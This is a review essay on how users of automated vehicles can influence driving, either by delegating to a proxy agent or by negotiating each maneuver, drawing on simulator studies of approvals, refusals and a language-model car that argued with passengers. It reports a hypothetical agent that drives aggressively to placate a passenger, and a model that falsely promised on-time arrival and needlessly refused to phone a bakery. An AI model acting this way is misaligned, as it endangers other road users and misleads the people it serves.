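# Delegation and moment-to-moment negotiation in interfaces for users of automated vehicles

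## What users of automated vehicles hand over

An automated vehicle is a car, taxi or shuttle in which software does some or all of the driving. Much of driving consists of settling small conflicts with other road users, such as who goes first at a crossing, how big a gap is enough for a merge, or whether to pass a slow van. Human drivers settle these conflicts with eye contact, small movements of the car and a sense of local custom. When software drives, designers can still give the person inside the vehicle (the user) a say in two broad ways. In moment-to-moment negotiation, the user takes part in individual maneuvers while the vehicle is deciding them, for instance by commanding, approving or objecting to a lane change. Under delegation, the user sets preferences and limits in advance, and software called a proxy agent uses them to settle conflicts on the user's behalf.

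Jansen (2026) argues in *From Human Negotiation to Agent Negotiation* that traffic will outgrow moment-to-moment negotiation and that users should delegate instead. In his example, set in a city of the near future, a passenger is riding toward a crossing in a shared automated vehicle. A pedestrian is about to step into the road, a cyclist is coming from the side, and a delivery robot is driving on the sidewalk. The vehicle brakes sooner than the passenger thought it would, seemingly to let the pedestrian go. The cyclist then speeds up and crosses first, while the robot stops because of an internal policy. Nothing goes wrong, but the events make no sense to the passenger, who cannot tell whether the vehicle was cautious because of the passenger's own settings, the cyclist, or roadside data that the passenger never sees. The passenger also cannot instruct the vehicle to "be more assertive in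 light traffic but always keep large safety gaps near pedestrians".

### Routes, maneuvers and steering

That wish concerns the tactical part of driving. SAE International's *automated driving*, a summary sheet from the engineering society that defines the levels of driving automation, splits driving into three parts. The strategic part is choosing a destination and waypoints. The tactical part is responding to events and deciding when to change lanes, turn or signal. The operational part is steering, braking, accelerating and watching the road. A maneuver is one tactical action, such as a lane change, a merge or yielding at a crossing.

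Jansen's passenger has kept the strategic part of driving and given up the tactical part and the steering. Few passengers will miss the steering, but the tactical part includes judgments on which reasonable people differ, such as how long to wait for a hesitant pedestrian, and whoever takes over the steering takes over those judgments too. Delegation and moment-to-moment negotiation are both meant to give passengers back some of those judgments while the vehicle continues to steer.

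How much of the driving task users can take back depends on their role. The SAE International standard *J3016 201806* (2018) defines Levels 0 to 5 of driving automation by what the user, the driving automation system and the rest of the vehicle each do to perform the driving task and to take over when something fails. Under these definitions, a person sitting in the vehicle can have one of three roles.

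At Levels 1 and 2 the user is a supervising driver. The system helps with steering, speed or both, and the driver watches the road throughout. According to Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation*, SAE now calls these levels "Driver Support Systems" to distinguish them from the automated driving systems of Levels 3 to 5. Because supervising drivers are already watching the road, they can command a maneuver, or approve or refuse a suggested one. A proxy agent could choose gaps for merging, which would leave the driver fewer decisions but save hardly any attention, because the driver would still have to watch every merge.

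At Level 3, the system performs the whole driving task and the user is a fallback driver, who may look away but must respond to a request to intervene. According to *Level of Driving Automation*, a law firm's table of the roles, the system issues this request in a timely way when it detects a relevant failure or is about to leave the conditions it can handle, and it disengages immediately if the driver requests control. The user can therefore always override a maneuver by taking control. An interface that requests approval for each merge would demand attention that Level 3 allows the user to direct elsewhere. A proxy agent is better suited to the periods between requests to intervene, provided that users cannot mistake its messages for a request to take over.

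At Levels 4 and 5 the user is a passenger with no driving duty, like the person in Jansen's scene. The system may delay disengaging when the user requests it. A passenger can ask for a maneuver, argue about one or set a policy beforehand, but may also be asleep, so any design that waits for approval needs a default action for when the passenger doesn't respond. Delegation has the fewest obstacles in this role.

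A user's role can change within a trip, because the level of automation depends on which feature is on. Someone may ride as a passenger on the highway and supervise in town, so preferences written for one role would have to make sense in the other.

### Two negotiations at the same crossing

Jansen's passenger wants to go when the vehicle slows, which is a user-vehicle conflict inside the cabin. The passenger also witnesses a traffic conflict outside, where the vehicle, the pedestrian, the cyclist and possibly the robot all need the same few meters of road at about the same time. *AgenticConflictLens* (2026), a system that searches long traffic videos for conflicts, defines a traffic conflict as two or more road users on converging or competing paths, plus a visible response such as braking, yielding or swerving. A camera above the crossing could record all of that but would miss the passenger's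 irritation.

Research has mostly studied the two conflicts separately. For the conflict outside the vehicle, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026), in *eHMI for All*, put 40 people into virtual traffic as pedestrians, cyclists and drivers of ordinary cars, where they met an automated vehicle with a light band that signaled its intention. In one driving scene, the participant wants to turn left at a four-way intersection without signs or lights. German priority rules require every vehicle there to wait for another, so someone has to go first. The light band improved perceived safety and trust in all three roles. The experiment included no role for people inside the automated vehicle. Negotiation between machines also leaves users out. In *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars* (2026), a vehicle proposes a path and speed to an intersection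 controller, which accepts the proposal or sends back other time windows.

The two negotiations are nonetheless linked, and a concession in one can leave people in the other worse off. *The Agent Is Not Your Driver* (Hardin, 2026) describes a hypothetical passenger who complains that the vehicle drives too carefully. A conversational agent with influence over the driving takes the complaint as a reason to drive more aggressively and cuts off other traffic. This resolves the conflict between user and vehicle but leaves the drivers behind worse off. *Relational Archetypes* (Lorente, Oueslati and Staes-Polet, 2026) makes the general point that a system can assist one person and compete with another in the same act, as when an automated vehicle serves its rider while threatening a taxi driver's livelihood. A proxy agent would link the two negotiations by design, because it would start negotiating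 with everyone else from whatever it had settled with the user.

### Situation awareness and calibrated trust

To argue sensibly about a maneuver, a user needs situation awareness. Psychologists use this term for perceiving what is around, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. It is most closely associated with Mica Endsley, whose 1995 theory Jansen cites. Jansen's passenger is weak in all three respects. The passenger feels the braking and sees the pedestrian but may have missed the cyclist, does not know why the vehicle slowed, and so cannot predict well what it will do next.

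More displays for the passenger might not fix this, because other people hold some of the missing knowledge. *Quo-Vadis Multi-Agent Automotive Research?* (Bazilinskyy, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes situation awareness in traffic as something that road users hold jointly and have to keep updating among themselves. It also found that little research studies it that way. Of the 19 people who answered its questionnaire, nearly all academics connected with one conference on automotive interfaces, none regularly ran studies with several interacting road users, and almost half had never run one. This small convenience sample does come from the community that would have to test a proposal like Jansen's.

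Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system as much as its abilities warrant. John Lee and Katrina See set out the idea in 2004, and Jansen treats it as a central aim, meaning that users should neither over-rely on automation nor avoid it. At the crossing, the right amount of trust depends on why the vehicle braked, which the passenger doesn't know. If it braked because it had detected the cyclist early, it was competently cautious and the passenger should trust it more. If it brakes for anyone standing near a curb, the passenger has reason to think its braking is merely overcautious.

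An explanation could supply the missing fact, but only if it comes from the system that made the decision. Hardin points out that the animated assistants now on sale in cars from NIO, Mercedes-Benz and MINI mostly run entertainment and comfort functions, and that in the great majority of research the talking agent is also separate from the driving system. Such an agent can comment on the braking much as another passenger might, but it speaks with the authority of the vehicle. A user who believes it may therefore gain trust without having better grounds for it.

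### The case for a personal mobility agent

Jansen argues that negotiating each maneuver does not scale. Road users differ in the gaps they accept, the risk they tolerate and how they like to be driven, and each acts under time pressure with partial information about the others. Current interfaces are mostly designed for one human dealing with one system. To handle the crossing scene, they would need extra explanations, a dialogue or a justification afterwards, all of which work only if the user has enough situation awareness to follow and judge the interaction. Jansen expects users to lack this awareness as robots, scooters and connected infrastructure join the traffic, and then to disengage, override the vehicle more often or come to distrust it in general.

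This is a forecast. Jansen does not count the conflicts in an ordinary trip or measure how many a person can follow. The scaling argument alone also does not justify proxy agents, because even if users cannot negotiate every maneuver, a manufacturer could give every vehicle the same cautious policy without asking anyone. Lorente and colleagues observe that designers have defaulted to risk-averse vehicles. Jansen's proposal therefore also depends on the premise that people will not accept automated driving that ignores their preferences. He holds this premise and refers to earlier work on conflicts between users and vehicles.

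The proposal gives each road user, including pedestrians, a "personal mobility agent" that performs three functions. For example, a pedestrian's agent might request larger safety gaps while a vehicle's agent negotiates for a smoother, slightly slower merge.

The first thing users hand over is preference modeling. The agent keeps a running model of its user, covering acceptable gaps, preferred acceleration, comfort limits, willingness to yield and tolerance for delays or detours. No preference can override safety or legal requirements.

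Users also hand over negotiation with other traffic. When the vehicle approaches a crossing, a merge, a roundabout or a slower vehicle, the agent identifies the maneuvers that are feasible within the safety rules and negotiates an outcome with the other automated actors. At a merge, one agent might propose to yield early for comfort, and the other might propose to go ahead if the gap is safe. Jansen does not specify the protocol they would use.

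The agent's third function is to manage the interface. It reports outcomes in short messages, such as "yielded early to maintain your preferred safety margin", and shows the trade-off when the vehicle does something the user does not expect. It also lets the user inspect and revise the delegation policy, meaning the preferences, limits and conditions under which the agent acts.

The agent builds its model of the user in three phases. During setup, it uses a few questions about comfort and efficiency, demographic data, perhaps a personality test, and a short calibration drive or simulation. In regular use, it adapts by recording which maneuvers the user accepts or overrides and occasionally asking for quick feedback. Over longer periods, it looks for changes in the user's behavior, lets the user edit the policy directly, and recalibrates. The second phase fits poorly with the purpose of the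 design because overrides are informative only if the user is paying attention. If a passenger is reading a book, the agent records every maneuver as accepted.

Jansen names four design tensions, and they are the most concrete part of the paper.

- **Preferences against safety and law.** A user may like tight gaps that the agent has to refuse. Should the agent report each refusal? If it does, it pulls the user back into the momentary decisions that delegation was supposed to remove.
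- **Personalization against manipulation.** Users of conversational systems sometimes probe them to see what they can get, and an agent that learns over months offers a bigger prize. Jansen suggests keeping the way the agent communicates separate from what it has permission to do. In Hardin's example, the agent could then answer the complaining passenger more patiently and keep exactly the same distance from other cars.
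- **Agent negotiation against mixed traffic.** Many road users will have no agent, so a proxy has to fall back on inferring intentions from behavior. When several agents and humans produce an outcome together, it also becomes hard to trace. Jansen wants the system to attribute each maneuver to a safety constraint, the user's policy, a guess about a human, or a compromise with another agent.
- **Convenience against awareness.** The agent could stay in the background and surface only important deviations, or it could periodically show summaries of its negotiations. Jansen does not know which users would prefer, or at what point less awareness starts to undermine their sense of being in charge.

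Hardin adds a more serious difficulty than these. He thinks that giving a conversational agent any control over the driving system is likely to create immense problems of safety assurance, because someone has to verify what an occupant's commands can make the vehicle do. Jansen would answer that the user can only move the agent within a space of permitted policies. That principle is sensible, but it makes whoever defines the space responsible for all of the safety assurance.

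### What has followed

Jansen wrote the paper for a workshop at the CHI conference in Barcelona in April 2026. It is a position paper of a few pages, with no prototype or user study. There is evidence for some of the parts it would build on, including Bayesian optimization, a method that uses a person's ratings so far to choose the next design to try. Jansen and colleagues had used it to tune the displays that show what an automated vehicle detects and plans. In an online study with 117 people, this raised trust, acceptance and perceived safety without adding to cognitive load. The study did not test negotiation between users and vehicles.

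No one seems to have gone on to test the complete design. A May 2026 copy of Jansen's publication list includes no such test, but it also omits the position paper, so this is weak evidence. Other groups have since worked on individual parts of the design.

*Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (2026) describes a framework that infers what a passenger wants and passes this to the vehicle's planner without changing the safety constraints. Its preference categories are still too coarse to capture fine individual differences, and a misread intention could produce inappropriate driving. In the *When2Talk* (2026) experiment, 41 people aged 30 or younger judged whether an in-car agent should speak at once, later or not at all. *Sharing the Road* (2026) and *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) have language models bargain over shares of the road,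 but one agent represents all automated vehicles and the other all human-driven ones, so neither represents an individual user's preferences.

*VehicleArena* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a simulation, is the closest related work. It gives each simulated passenger one agent that makes requests about routes, driving style and cabin devices, and a second that drives and tries to fulfill them, while other vehicles make their own trips. There are no human users, and the vehicles exchange no offers, affecting each other only through their movement. In tasks with several such vehicles, all nine language models tested as drivers lowered the share of surrounding vehicles that reached their destinations, compared with the simulator's ordinary traffic controller. Hesitation could account for part of the effect, because deadlines were normally only about ten seconds beyond the reference run. Jansen's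 shared safety rules and negotiation would have to prevent this kind of harm to vehicles that the passenger's agent has no reason to consider.

In *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026) asked 126 licensed drivers, most of them in Germany, how much autonomy they would give a car for each of 14 functions. The scale ran from 0 (the user acts without help) through 1 (the car suggests an action), 2 (it acts after approval) and 3 (it acts unless the user vetoes it) to 4 (it acts on its own). Weather updates averaged 2.77. Overtaking averaged 1.48, between suggestion and approval, so the typical respondent asked for the sort of interface that Jansen wants to leave behind. However, the survey described no traffic situation and did not ask people to imagine themselves as passengers without a driving duty. For anyone building a proxy agent, the sources of variation in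 the answers may matter more than the averages. Differences between people accounted for 20% of the variation and differences between functions for another 20%. The remaining 60% came from individual preferences about particular functions, mixed with noise. A setup question about how much autonomy someone likes in general would therefore be of little help in predicting how that person wants to overtake.

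## Deciding each maneuver with the vehicle

Engineers proposed cars that would let users command single maneuvers twenty years before Jansen argued that users should stop doing so. Since then, moment-to-moment negotiation has taken three forms: users command a maneuver, approve one that the vehicle proposes, or contest the vehicle's rejection of a maneuver they requested. Experiments on the last two forms mostly tested young adults in Germany in driving simulators, so they are better evidence of how people handle these interfaces than of how often people would use them in a real car.

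### Commanding maneuvers

Winner and Hakuli (2006), in *Conduct-by-wire*, proposed a car in which the driver picks a maneuver, such as a lane change, and sets parameters such as the speed, while the automation steers, accelerates and brakes. To pass a slow truck, the driver would order a lane change to the left, perhaps raise the speed, and then order a lane change back. They wanted to combine driver assistance systems with by-wire technology, in which electronic signals replace the mechanical link between the driver's controls and the wheels.

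However, one order can contain several decisions. A car told to turn left at a crossing still has to find a gap in oncoming traffic, and the driver may have pressed the button before any of that traffic came into view. Geyer's gate concept deals with this problem. According to *An Interaction Framework for a Cooperation between Fully ...*, it divides the driving task at the decision points that arise during a maneuver. In the left turn, one gate would lie just before the oncoming lane, and the driver or the automation has to decide by that point whether the car goes on or waits.

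The concept works only if drivers have enough time to decide before each gate. A car approaching the crossing at 50 km/h needs about 32 meters to stop if it brakes gently, at 3 meters per second squared. If the driver takes three seconds to decide, the car covers another 42 meters, so the driver has to start judging the gap about 74 meters before the gate. The gap may have closed by the time the car arrives. Designers could make the car approach more slowly, but this would hold up the traffic behind. They could also let the automation decide wherever the driver would be too late, but the driver would then no longer control part of the maneuver he or she ordered.

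Using the interface also takes attention. According to *Touch Screen Maneuver Approval Mechanisms for Highly Automated Vehicles* (Walch, Baumann and colleagues, 2017), the first version of Conduct-by-Wire had maneuver buttons on a touchscreen at the steering wheel, and users looked at it longer and more often than at ordinary controls. Its successor, pieDrive, used a head-up display to project the maneuvers into the driver's view of the road and moved the input to a touchpad on the armrest. The driver touched the middle of the pad, dragged a finger to one of the maneuvers on a semicircle and lifted the finger to give the order.

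Other researchers varied when and how drivers give input. Albert and colleagues built one interface in which a touch started the maneuver at once and another in which the driver dragged maneuvers into a queue for the automation to carry out. The queue is a small step toward delegation, because the driver decides a little before the situation arises. *User defined Voice* builds on Winner and Hakuli's idea to let drivers intervene with a single maneuver instead of taking over the whole car.

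H-Mode, in which the H stands for horse, is modeled on a rider who can guide the animal closely or give it a loose rein. It has no menu of maneuvers. *Towards cooperative guidance and control of highly automated vehicles* (Flemisch, Bengler and colleagues, 2014) compares it with Conduct-by-Wire. In Conduct-by-Wire, driver and automation cooperate mainly on which maneuver to perform, while in H-Mode they also share control of the car's movement through an interface that gives active feedback to the driver's hand. A driver who pushes toward the left lane while the automation resists can feel the disagreement at once and push harder or give way. In a handbook chapter, Altendorf, Baltzer and colleagues describe three levels of assistance and automation in H-Mode, with fluid changes between them.

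The evidence for both concepts is thin. Flemisch and colleagues report good performance and acceptance, but their results come from pilot studies of prototypes. Both concepts also keep the driver continuously involved, so they suit supervising drivers better than fallback drivers or passengers.

### Approving what the vehicle proposes

With an approval interface, users can read or play until the vehicle requests their approval. Walch and colleagues built one for situations in which an automated car cannot see enough to decide alone. In their driving simulator, 18 people played a quiz on a tablet while the car drove. In two scenes, the car came up behind a slow or standing car, and its sensors could not cover enough of the road for it to overtake. In the third, it had to join a priority road at a T junction, which it could do unaided but only very slowly. Participants could approve the maneuver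 on a touchscreen or let the car carry on as before.

The experiment compared three ways of approving a maneuver. In the one-tap version, the car gave all its spoken instructions together and a single tap started the maneuver. In the version with a confirmation dialog, participants first tapped to plan the overtaking, then heard what to check, and tapped a second button labeled "lane free". In the countdown version, the button stayed inactive for 3.5 to 6 seconds. Each participant experienced every scene with every version, for a total of 162 trials.

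In 79% of their answers after the trials, participants said they would not have preferred to perform the maneuver by hand. Fifteen of the 18 found the one-tap version the most self-explanatory and the closest to their expectations, but for overtaking they most often judged the confirmation dialog suitable. Ratings of workload and usability hardly differed, despite the dialog's extra tap.

Six approvals went wrong, and two of them ended in head-on collisions. In two more, participants started to overtake where they could not see far enough ahead, and the car finished just in time. In the last two, they approved a merge into traffic at the T junction and canceled it before anything happened. All six occurred with the one-tap or the countdown version. This is only weak evidence for the confirmation dialog, since six independent mistakes spread at random over the three versions would all miss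 the dialog about one time in eleven. None of the mistakes happened in a participant's first trial with a version, so unfamiliar buttons are an unlikely cause. People may have grown careless after approving successfully, but the experiment was too small to test this. The simulated automation had no safety features that could have stopped a bad maneuver.

A user behind a van often has no better view past it than the vehicle does. In *Should I stay or Should I go?* (Pichen, Figalová and Baumann, 2022), 27 participants sat in a simulated Level 4 car on a two-lane rural road and repeatedly caught up with a van doing 70 km/h. At 45 meters from the van, the car offered to overtake. With a function called Sneak Peek, participants could first shift the car sideways within its lane to see the road ahead. If they ignored the offer, the car followed the van until the van turned off at the next intersection.

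The study compared two sets of controls. On a touchscreen, participants moved a slider to shift the car and pressed a button to overtake. With the familiar controls, they turned the steering wheel slightly to shift the car and used the indicator to start overtaking. Each participant had nine encounters with each set, for a total of 486 across all participants.

Participants used the Sneak Peek in 83% of the encounters, but in only 64% when the van kept to the right of its lane and blocked less of the view, so they seem to have used it when it was useful. Approval took 14.3 seconds on average with the touchscreen and 6.9 seconds with the wheel and indicator. Even at the van's speed, a car travels almost 280 meters in 14.3 seconds. While deciding, participants kept their eyes on the oncoming road 77% of the time with the touchscreen and 97% with the wheel. Nineteen preferred the wheel and indicator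 overall, although 15 would rather have given approval with the on-screen button, partly because the indicator already has another function.

Participants accepted 97.7% of the offers, and five overtakes ended in accidents with oncoming vehicles. In their discussion, Pichen and colleagues instead describe these five as cases in which an oncoming vehicle had to slow down or crashed. They consider this rare and regard it as support for the approach. But it is about one in a hundred encounters, which would be far too high on a real road even if some of the five were only near misses.

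In both experiments, users mainly helped the vehicle see, for example by checking whether the oncoming lane was free. That question has a correct answer, and users almost always answered yes, so their answers tell a designer little about how they like to be driven. The results therefore support asking for users' approval to compensate for weak sensors, a need that should shrink as sensors improve. They are much weaker evidence about maneuvers on which reasonable people differ. The survey by Zepf and colleagues found that people wanted some say in overtaking, but a survey cannot show how well they would use it.

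Letting users veto a maneuver requires less of them than asking for their approval, because they do nothing if they are satisfied. *Examining Psychological Conflict-Handling Strategies for Highly Automated Vehicles* (Stampf, Colley and colleagues, 2024) summarizes an experiment by Woide and colleagues that compared three systems for an overtaking car. One allowed no intervention, one let participants abort the overtaking with the brake pedal or a touch button, and one let them take over the driving. Participants preferred the option to abort, which gave them about as much sense of control as a full takeover. But the lack of a veto doesn't show whether the user agreed or was asleep. Jansen's plan to learn from accepted maneuvers has the same weakness.

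### When the vehicle refuses

Approvals and vetoes work well when the vehicle's plan roughly matches what the user wants. To find out where the two might conflict, Stampf, Colley and colleagues (2024) studied disagreements between drivers and passengers in ordinary cars for *Exploring Passenger-Automated Vehicle Negotiation Utilizing Large Language Models for Natural Interaction*. They surveyed 50 people online in German, including eight professional cab drivers. Thirteen said they had never had such a disagreement. The others described 157 conflicts, which the researchers traced to 17 sources.

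Most of the conflicts came from different views of risk, such as disagreements about speed, the distance to the car in front, braking or overtaking. Others came from differences in knowledge or skill, such as who knew the area better, and some were matters of preference in which safety was not the main concern. In the survey's 190 answers about how people had handled these conflicts, passengers often opened a negotiation, while drivers accepted requests, rejected them or negotiated in similar proportions.

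An automated vehicle is less free to accept a user's requests, because some are illegal. Stampf, Knuth and colleagues (2024), in *Law and Order*, showed 49 German drivers three short videos of a vehicle that obeyed the law to the user's disadvantage. It kept to 60 km/h while others passed, left the required gap, which other cars squeezed into, and drove past a friend waiting in a no-stopping zone and parked a hundred meters further on. In the scene with the friend, 17 respondents wanted the vehicle to behave differently, but 37 would have behaved differently themselves, nearly all by stopping. About three quarters would have taken control.

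Many people apparently want a law-abiding vehicle but would still overrule it when it inconveniences them. This makes it harder to respect users' preferences, because their answers depend on when they are asked. Most people would have chosen driving on in a questionnaire about how the vehicle should behave, but given a takeover button, most would have used it to stop.

In a virtual-reality experiment, Stampf and colleagues then had 30 people pick up a man standing in a no-stopping zone. In some trials participants drove themselves, with or without a spoken warning, and in others they told an automated vehicle to stop. A researcher listened and triggered the vehicle's replies from a keyboard. The vehicle responded to the illegal request in one of three ways: it offered to hand over the driving, asked for confirmation and then stopped, or refused and drove on to a parking area, where the man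 arrived after about a minute. Each participant experienced every version twice, once with other cars parked illegally along the road.

When participants drove without a warning, they stopped in the zone in 52 of 60 drives. They stopped in 41 of 60 when the automated vehicle offered them the wheel, in 46 of 60 when they only had to confirm, and in none when it refused. Yet refusal felt no worse than the other two responses. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated conflict between 3.15 and 3.32 for all three, compared with 1.80 for driving without a warning. A Bayesian analysis found strong evidence that the type of response made no difference to perceived conflict, and moderate evidence that it made none to trust. A warning raised conflict to 3.24 even when drivers kept full control, so participants may have reacted more to being reminded of the rule than to losing the decision.

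Stampf and colleagues conclude that vehicles should preferably reject illegal requests. In their experiment, however, the man always got his lift, even when the vehicle rejected the request. They acknowledge that ratings might have been different if the vehicle had refused without offering an alternative.

Participants had more to lose in Stampf and colleagues' persuasion experiment. The 36 participants had two minutes to reach a bakery and collect a birthday cake before closing time, but the vehicle would arrive a minute late if it kept to the speed limits. They could use buttons to raise the target speed in steps of 5 km/h, or take over the driving. When they first tried to exceed the limit of 60 km/h, the vehicle either stayed silent or spoke one of eleven messages. These included an explanation that they might have to pay a fine, a thank-you, an apology, an order, a joke that obeying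 would bring good weather, and a threat to report them. The vehicle then asked whether they still wanted to drive faster, and users of the speed buttons needed only one more press to do so.

These strategies failed in the car, although most had worked for Babel and colleagues, whose cleaning robot used them to get people to leave a kitchen. Every participant tried to speed in every condition, and only five of the 432 drives stayed within the limit. Maximum speeds were no lower with the messages than without. The threat led nine participants to take over the driving, compared with three when the vehicle was silent and one when it explained the fine. Most of the messages also increased perceived conflict, although the polite and explanatory ones did not reduce trust or acceptance.

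Participants said that several of the messages had influenced their decisions more than silence had, but their driving showed no sign of this. A designer who relied on questionnaires would therefore have overestimated the effect of persuasion. The simulator may have made persuasion look less effective than it is, because participants could not be fined or hurt, even though the task description warned of hidden speed cameras.

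### Arguing with a language model

Because a single spoken message leaves no room for bargaining, Stampf and colleagues also tested a vehicle that could hold a conversation, in the same paper as the survey of 157 conflicts. Participants again had to reach a bakery before it closed, but this time it closed in three minutes and they were expected to arrive two minutes late. The virtual car had no steering wheel, rejected every request to take over and never exceeded the speed limit. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model when the researchers used it in February 2024, generated the car's replies with a delay of about three seconds. The researchers instructed it to act as a driver talking to a passenger and to use no more than three sentences at a time.

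Each participant made six drives, five each with a different strategy for handling the conflict and one with a silent vehicle as the baseline. The researchers took the dominant, evasive and transparent strategies directly from their survey. They added the motivating strategy and the appeal to social norms after finding similar arguments among the answers. The model adapted its replies to what participants said in one group, but repeated its first reply word for word in the other.

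The researchers recruited 16 people and excluded two from the group with fixed replies, which left eight with adaptive replies and six with fixed ones. After each drive, they asked participants whether they would have liked to take the wheel.

| Strategy | How the vehicle replied | Wanted the wheel, adaptive replies (of 8) | Wanted the wheel, fixed replies (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent baseline | Rejected requests without speaking | 7 | 6 |
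| Dominant | Dismissed the request and did not explain | 7 | 6 |
| Social norms | Appealed to guilt, family and friends | 7 | 6 |
| Evasive | Made excuses or offered music | 7 | 5 |
| Motivating | Stressed the dangers of speeding or the benefits of the limit | 7 | 4 |
| Transparent | Asked about the hurry, explained the risks, suggested alternatives | 6 | 4 |

Participants found the adaptive vehicle more useful and more pleasant than the one with fixed replies. Its satisfaction rating averaged −0.36 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with −1.28 for the vehicle with fixed replies. The transparent strategy scored highest at −0.07, just below neutral, while the silent vehicle scored −1.59. Compared with silence, the transparent strategy also lowered frustration from 16.4 to 10.0 on a scale from 1 to 21. Ratings of conflict and of feeling understood did not differ significantly between strategies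 or between the two groups.

Adaptive replies made the refusal more agreeable, but they did not make participants more willing to leave the driving to the vehicle. Over all six drives, participants wanted the wheel in 41 of 48 cases with adaptive replies and in 31 of 36 with fixed ones, about 85% in each group.

The evasive and transparent strategies received similar overall ratings. Stampf and colleagues infer that more than one approach could work, since distraction might ease an uncomfortable situation. Because the ratings were so close, however, a manufacturer that tuned its vehicle only for satisfaction could end up with one that plays music instead of giving reasons.

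All of these numbers come from very small groups. The researchers calculated that they needed 16 participants even assuming a large effect, and in a group of six, one or two people who dislike talking to machines can shift the average considerably. The comparison between strategies is somewhat more reliable than the one between adaptive and fixed replies, because every participant experienced all six conditions.

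The transcripts may be more informative than the ratings. Most participants first asked the vehicle to drive faster or, more politely, asked whether it was on the fastest route. When it did not speed up, some tried to get around the restriction. Five bargained for an extra 2 or 5 km/h or argued that the empty street made speeding acceptable. Another claim was that there was an emergency, and another was that the road sign gave a higher limit. Stampf and colleagues doubt that passengers would try to fool a human driver in this way.

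The model also made mistakes. After a long discussion, it falsely assured one participant that they would arrive on time. Twice it took its role as a driver too literally and declined to phone the bakery because calling while driving would be unsafe. Yet a phone call was among the best solutions from these conversations, because it served the participant's purpose without breaking the limit. Human negotiators often make progress in the same way, by shifting their attention from a demand to the reason behind it.

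GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old, and a current model would probably avoid some of these mistakes. The bargaining and the invented emergency are less likely to disappear, since they came from the participants. Some later work gives the vehicle more room to accommodate people. For example, the framework in *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (2026) could let the vehicle drive faster for a hurried passenger, but not above the limit.

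### What the user gains and what it costs

The best reason to let users object is that the vehicle may be wrong. Stampf and colleagues point out that an automated vehicle can misread a traffic sign, especially in bad weather or when the sign is partly covered, and would then try to persuade the user based on the wrong speed limit. A user who replied that the limit is higher would be correcting a real error, whereas in the conversation experiment the same claim was an attempt to get around the rules. If the vehicle accepted such claims, users could negotiate the speed limit, but always dismissing them would deprive it of a chance to correct its mistakes.

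Designers can avoid part of this dilemma by considering what a request would change. A request for a larger gap or a lower speed rarely needs proof, because little goes wrong if the user's reason is poor. If the user makes a claim about a sign, the vehicle could compare its camera reading with a map. If the user claims an emergency, it could call for help or drive to the nearest hospital within the speed limit. Researchers would still have to test whether people in a real emergency would accept these responses, and several participants in the conversation experiment worried about this case.

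Time is a harder constraint. Pichen's participants needed between 7 and 14 seconds to approve an overtaking maneuver, even though they were expecting the question. GPT-4 Turbo took about three seconds to produce each reply, not counting the time needed to reach agreement. Such delays are acceptable behind a slow van or during a disagreement about speed, but many merges would be over before a decision was reached. Users who have been reading also need time to regain situation awareness before they can judge a gap in traffic.

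Badly timed approvals can also harm other road users. The oncoming drivers in the approval experiments were simulated, but real ones would have had no say in the decisions that led to the collisions. A badly timed approval is more dangerous than a badly timed refusal, which usually just means a few more seconds behind a van. An approval interface is therefore safest when the vehicle can still abort a maneuver that the user has wrongly approved. Walch and colleagues left this feature out of their simulation.

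Participants could have settled much of what they argued about before the trip. In both bakery experiments, the disagreement was about whether to exceed the speed limit, and the answer did not depend on what another car would do in the next few seconds. Stampf and colleagues suggest negotiating goals before travel, though the vehicle would need to know the user's motives. This would probably not end the arguments, because when asked about the friend in the no-stopping zone, people wanted the vehicle to do one thing but would have done another themselves. Someone who accepts the speed limit before setting off may still ask for another 5 km/h when the bakery is about to close.

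## How many traffic decisions a person can take part in

Jansen's claim that moment-to-moment negotiation does not scale involves two limits, and a design can overcome only one of them. Users may be too slow for a particular decision, or they may be fast enough for each decision but face too many of them.

### The time before one maneuver

To influence a maneuver, users have to notice the traffic conflict, understand it, decide what they want and enter an answer. The vehicle then needs time to process the answer. The deadline condition is that all of this takes less time than remains before the maneuver:

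notice + understand + decide + enter + system delay < time before the maneuver

A vehicle moving at 50 km/h covers 13.9 meters per second, so it reaches a crossing 40 meters ahead in 2.9 seconds. The language model in Stampf and colleagues' conversation experiment took about three seconds to reply, so even if the passenger objected instantly, the vehicle would reach the crossing before the model finished its first reply. A newer model might respond faster, and a button needs hardly any processing time, but neither shortens the time the user needs to take part.

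If the question is whether to stop, the user has less than 2.9 seconds, because the answer has to arrive before the vehicle begins to brake. Gentle braking takes 32 of the 40 meters, as in the left-turn example, which leaves 8 meters, or 0.6 seconds. Slowing down helps a lot because braking distance falls with the square of the speed. At 30 km/h the vehicle needs less than 12 meters to stop, and the user has 3.4 seconds. But slowing before every crossing to give the user time to think is already the cautious option, chosen before the user has answered.

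The vehicle could also ask earlier. Pichen and colleagues' participants took 6.9 seconds on average to approve an overtaking maneuver with the steering wheel and indicator. To allow that much time at 50 km/h and still be able to stop, the vehicle would have to ask about 128 meters before the crossing. At that point, a cyclist riding at 18 km/h who will reach the crossing at the same time as the vehicle is 46 meters down the side street. A building may hide the cyclist, so the user might not yet see who the question is about.

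### How quickly people respond

Most measurements relevant to the deadline condition come from research on takeovers, in which a fallback driver has to resume driving. Takeover time is the time from the request, or from the event that makes a takeover necessary, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. Zhang and colleagues collected these times from 129 studies in a meta-analysis that researchers still use.

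The mean takeover times average 2.72 seconds and range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, according to the review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025). The top of that range is misleading. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) used 519 mean times from the meta-analysis to train a prediction model and excluded the only value above 8.7 seconds as an outlier. Each value is the mean for a group of drivers, so individual drivers can be much slower than these figures suggest.

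An average fallback driver would thus take over just within the 2.9 seconds before the crossing, but long after the 0.6 seconds in which the vehicle can still stop gently. The comparison is rough, because times measured in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. The review also cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. These were probably test drivers who were already watching the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone who has been reading would take over.

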